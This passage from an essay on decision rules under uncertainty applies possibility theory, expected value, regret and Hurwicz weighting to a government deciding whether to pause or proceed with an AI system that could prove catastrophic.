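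A small amount of evidence can break this tie. If someone finds a reason to lower the possibility of disaster during a pause from 1 to 0.99, pausing gets a pessimistic value of 0.01 and becomes the preferred option. The decision then depends on which of two barely examined dangers has a possibility slightly below 1.

Ties of this kind also hide differences between options, which specialists call the drowning effect. Suppose catastrophe is fully possible and worth 0 under two training plans, but success is worth 1 under plan A and only 0.7 under plan B. Plan A is better if training succeeds and no worse otherwise, yet both plans have a pessimistic value of 0.

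Now suppose a new safeguard raises the value of the bad outcome to 0.9 under both plans. Plan A's pessimistic value becomes 0.9 and plan B's becomes 0.7, so A is now strictly better. An identical change to both plans has altered how they compare, which violates the sure-thing principle that results common to two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their general rule violates this principle.

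A government can work around the drowning effect by first discarding any plan that another plan beats or equals in every outcome. That would remove plan B, but it can't settle the choice between proceeding and pausing when either could end in disaster.

### One scale for possibility and value

Both rules compare a degree of possibility directly with a value. In the example, the government pauses when 1 − Π is less than 0.6, which makes sense only if a necessity of 0.6 is in some way equal to a value of 0.6. Economists and decision theorists call this assumption commensurability.

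In an example from Fargier and Perny, one state of the world has a possibility of 1 and another 0.5, and there are four results, ranked from best to worst. Option f gives the best result in the more possible state and the worst in the other. Option g gives the second- and third-best results.

| Values of the four results, best to worst | Pessimistic value of f | Pessimistic value of g | Better option |
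|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | f |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | g |

Both rows have the same order of results and the same possibilities, but the choice reverses. The government's choice can reverse in the same way. If it knows only that a pause is better than a catastrophe and worse than success, it could label the pause 0.8 instead of 0.6. The threshold for pausing then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a possibility of 0.3 now leads to a pause.

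Fargier and Perny also show that expected value has the same weakness when the values are only a ranking. But the problem matters more for the possibilistic rules, because they are supposed to need only rankings. To place possibility and value on one scale, an analyst has to question the decision-maker, for example by asking how possible a catastrophe would have to be before pausing and proceeding seemed equally good. If the answer is 0.4, then a pause is worth 0.6. In a choice this simple, however, the answer is already a decision rule (pause if a catastrophe is more possible than 0.4), so the formula adds nothing.

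*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* starts with a person's preferences between options and gives conditions under which those preferences fit the pessimistic or the optimistic rule. An observer could then test the theory by watching what people choose. Officials' choices about AI may not meet these conditions, and the sure-thing example gives some reason to hope they wouldn't.

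Fargier and Perny propose a rule that needs no common scale. It compares how possible it is that each option does at least as well as the other, and picks the option with the higher possibility. Proceeding does better if no catastrophe occurs, which has a possibility of 1, and pausing does better if one occurs. The government would therefore proceed even if catastrophe had a possibility of 0.99, whether the catastrophe meant a bankrupt company or human extinction. For dangers as large as extinction, ignoring the stakes is worse than assuming a common scale.

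### Expected value and robust plans

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is 1 − p, so a government that maximizes expected value would pause when p exceeds 40%. The pessimistic rule applies the same threshold to the possibility of catastrophe. If possibility is an upper probability, the pessimistic government acts as though the true probability were the highest the evidence allows.

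The threshold depends only on the value assigned to a pause, and 0.6 is probably too low for an existential danger. That value implies that a pause would lose 40% as much as the catastrophe. If the loss were 1%, the pause would be worth 0.99, and the pessimistic government would pause whenever the possibility of catastrophe exceeded 0.01.

The rules differ more when there is a compromise. Suppose the government can approve the system in stages, with a test at each stage that limits the damage if something is wrong:

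| Plan | Value if the system is safe | Value if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proceed in stages | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Pause | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By expected value, the staged plan is best when the probability of danger is between about 23% and 71%. Under the pessimistic rule, it is never the sole best option. Proceeding at once ranks first when the possibility of danger is below 0.15, proceeding and the staged plan have the same value from 0.15 to 0.4, and a pause ranks first above 0.4. Because the rule uses only minima and maxima, it can't reward a plan for being fairly good in both cases.

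The last column uses regret, which is how much less a plan achieves than the best plan would have in the same circumstances. For example, if the system is dangerous, the best plan is a pause, worth 0.6, so proceeding has a regret of 0.6. The staged plan's regret is never more than 0.15, and it is the best choice for someone who wants to keep the largest regret small. This calculation doesn't require a probability or a possibility value.

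Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for problems of deep uncertainty, often uses regret in this way. Analysts run each plan through many simulated futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and then study the futures in which it fails. The method suits AI policy because it doesn't require experts to agree on a forecast. But analysts still have to choose the futures, and a plan can look robust only because they left out the cases that would break it. Degrees of possibility could help them choose. Analysts could require a plan to work in every future with a possibility above, say, 0.2, and publish the evidence against each future they excluded.

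An official who is willing to treat possibilities as upper probabilities can instead calculate each plan's expected value at the least favourable probability within the limits. With Π = 0.3 and N = 0, that probability is 30% for both plans that go ahead. The staged plan is then worth 0.745, proceeding 0.7 and pausing 0.6. Dubois and colleagues describe such lower expectations as mild versions of Wald's rule. Lower expectations keep the caution of the pessimistic rule but, unlike it, depend on the size of every gain and loss.

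### Alarm or delay

High possibilities could alarm governments, as Lohn expects high plausibilities to do, because the less anyone knows about a technology, the more dangerous it can appear. Low necessities could instead delay action, because an official who waits for a positive necessity may not act until the danger is more likely than not.

Converting a single probability into a pair and then applying the rules shows the size of both effects. The values are those of the original example, in which a pause is worth 0.6:

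| Rule | Conversion | The government pauses if the forecast exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None | 40% |
| Pessimistic | Most specific | 40% |
| Pessimistic | Inverse pignistic | 20% |
| Optimistic | Most specific | 50% |
| Optimistic | Inverse pignistic | 70% |

With the inverse pignistic conversion, the same forecast of 30% leads a pessimistic government to pause and an optimistic one to proceed. The possibility and necessity values favour neither choice until someone decides which of them to act on, so both charges are correct, but about different decision rules.

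The charge of alarmism is strongest when analysts assess how possible the dangers of AI are but don't do the same for the dangers of restricting it. A government that pauses AI development because catastrophe is fully possible should ask whether disaster during a pause is fully possible too. If it is, possibility gives no reason to prefer either course, and the government needs evidence about how a pause would work.

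The charge of delay is harder to answer, because waiting for proof looks prudent, and often is when people can survive the danger and learn from it. But the necessity of an unprecedented catastrophe may stay at 0 until very late, since it rises only when evidence counts against every safe outcome. Juanchich and colleagues make the related argument that low-probability events are often the ones that most need preparation, and that calling a 20% chance of a severe event "unlikely" may discourage people from preparing.

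The choice between the rules determines who has the burden of proof. The pessimistic rule requires those who want to proceed to find evidence against catastrophe, while the optimistic rule requires those who want to pause to find evidence against safety. NASA and its critics had the same disagreement about satellites.

A government could also take a position between the rules. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of an option's worst and best results, with more weight on the worst result for a more pessimistic decision-maker. Under total ignorance about AI, proceeding has a worst value of 0 and a best value of 1. If a pause is safe and has a value of 0.6, the government pauses when its weight on the worst result is above 0.4. If a pause could also end in disaster and nothing rules that out, both options have a worst value of 0, and the government proceeds at any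 weight below 1 because proceeding has the higher best value. A forecaster can supply evidence about how safe a pause would be, but the weight is a political choice that officials should state openly.
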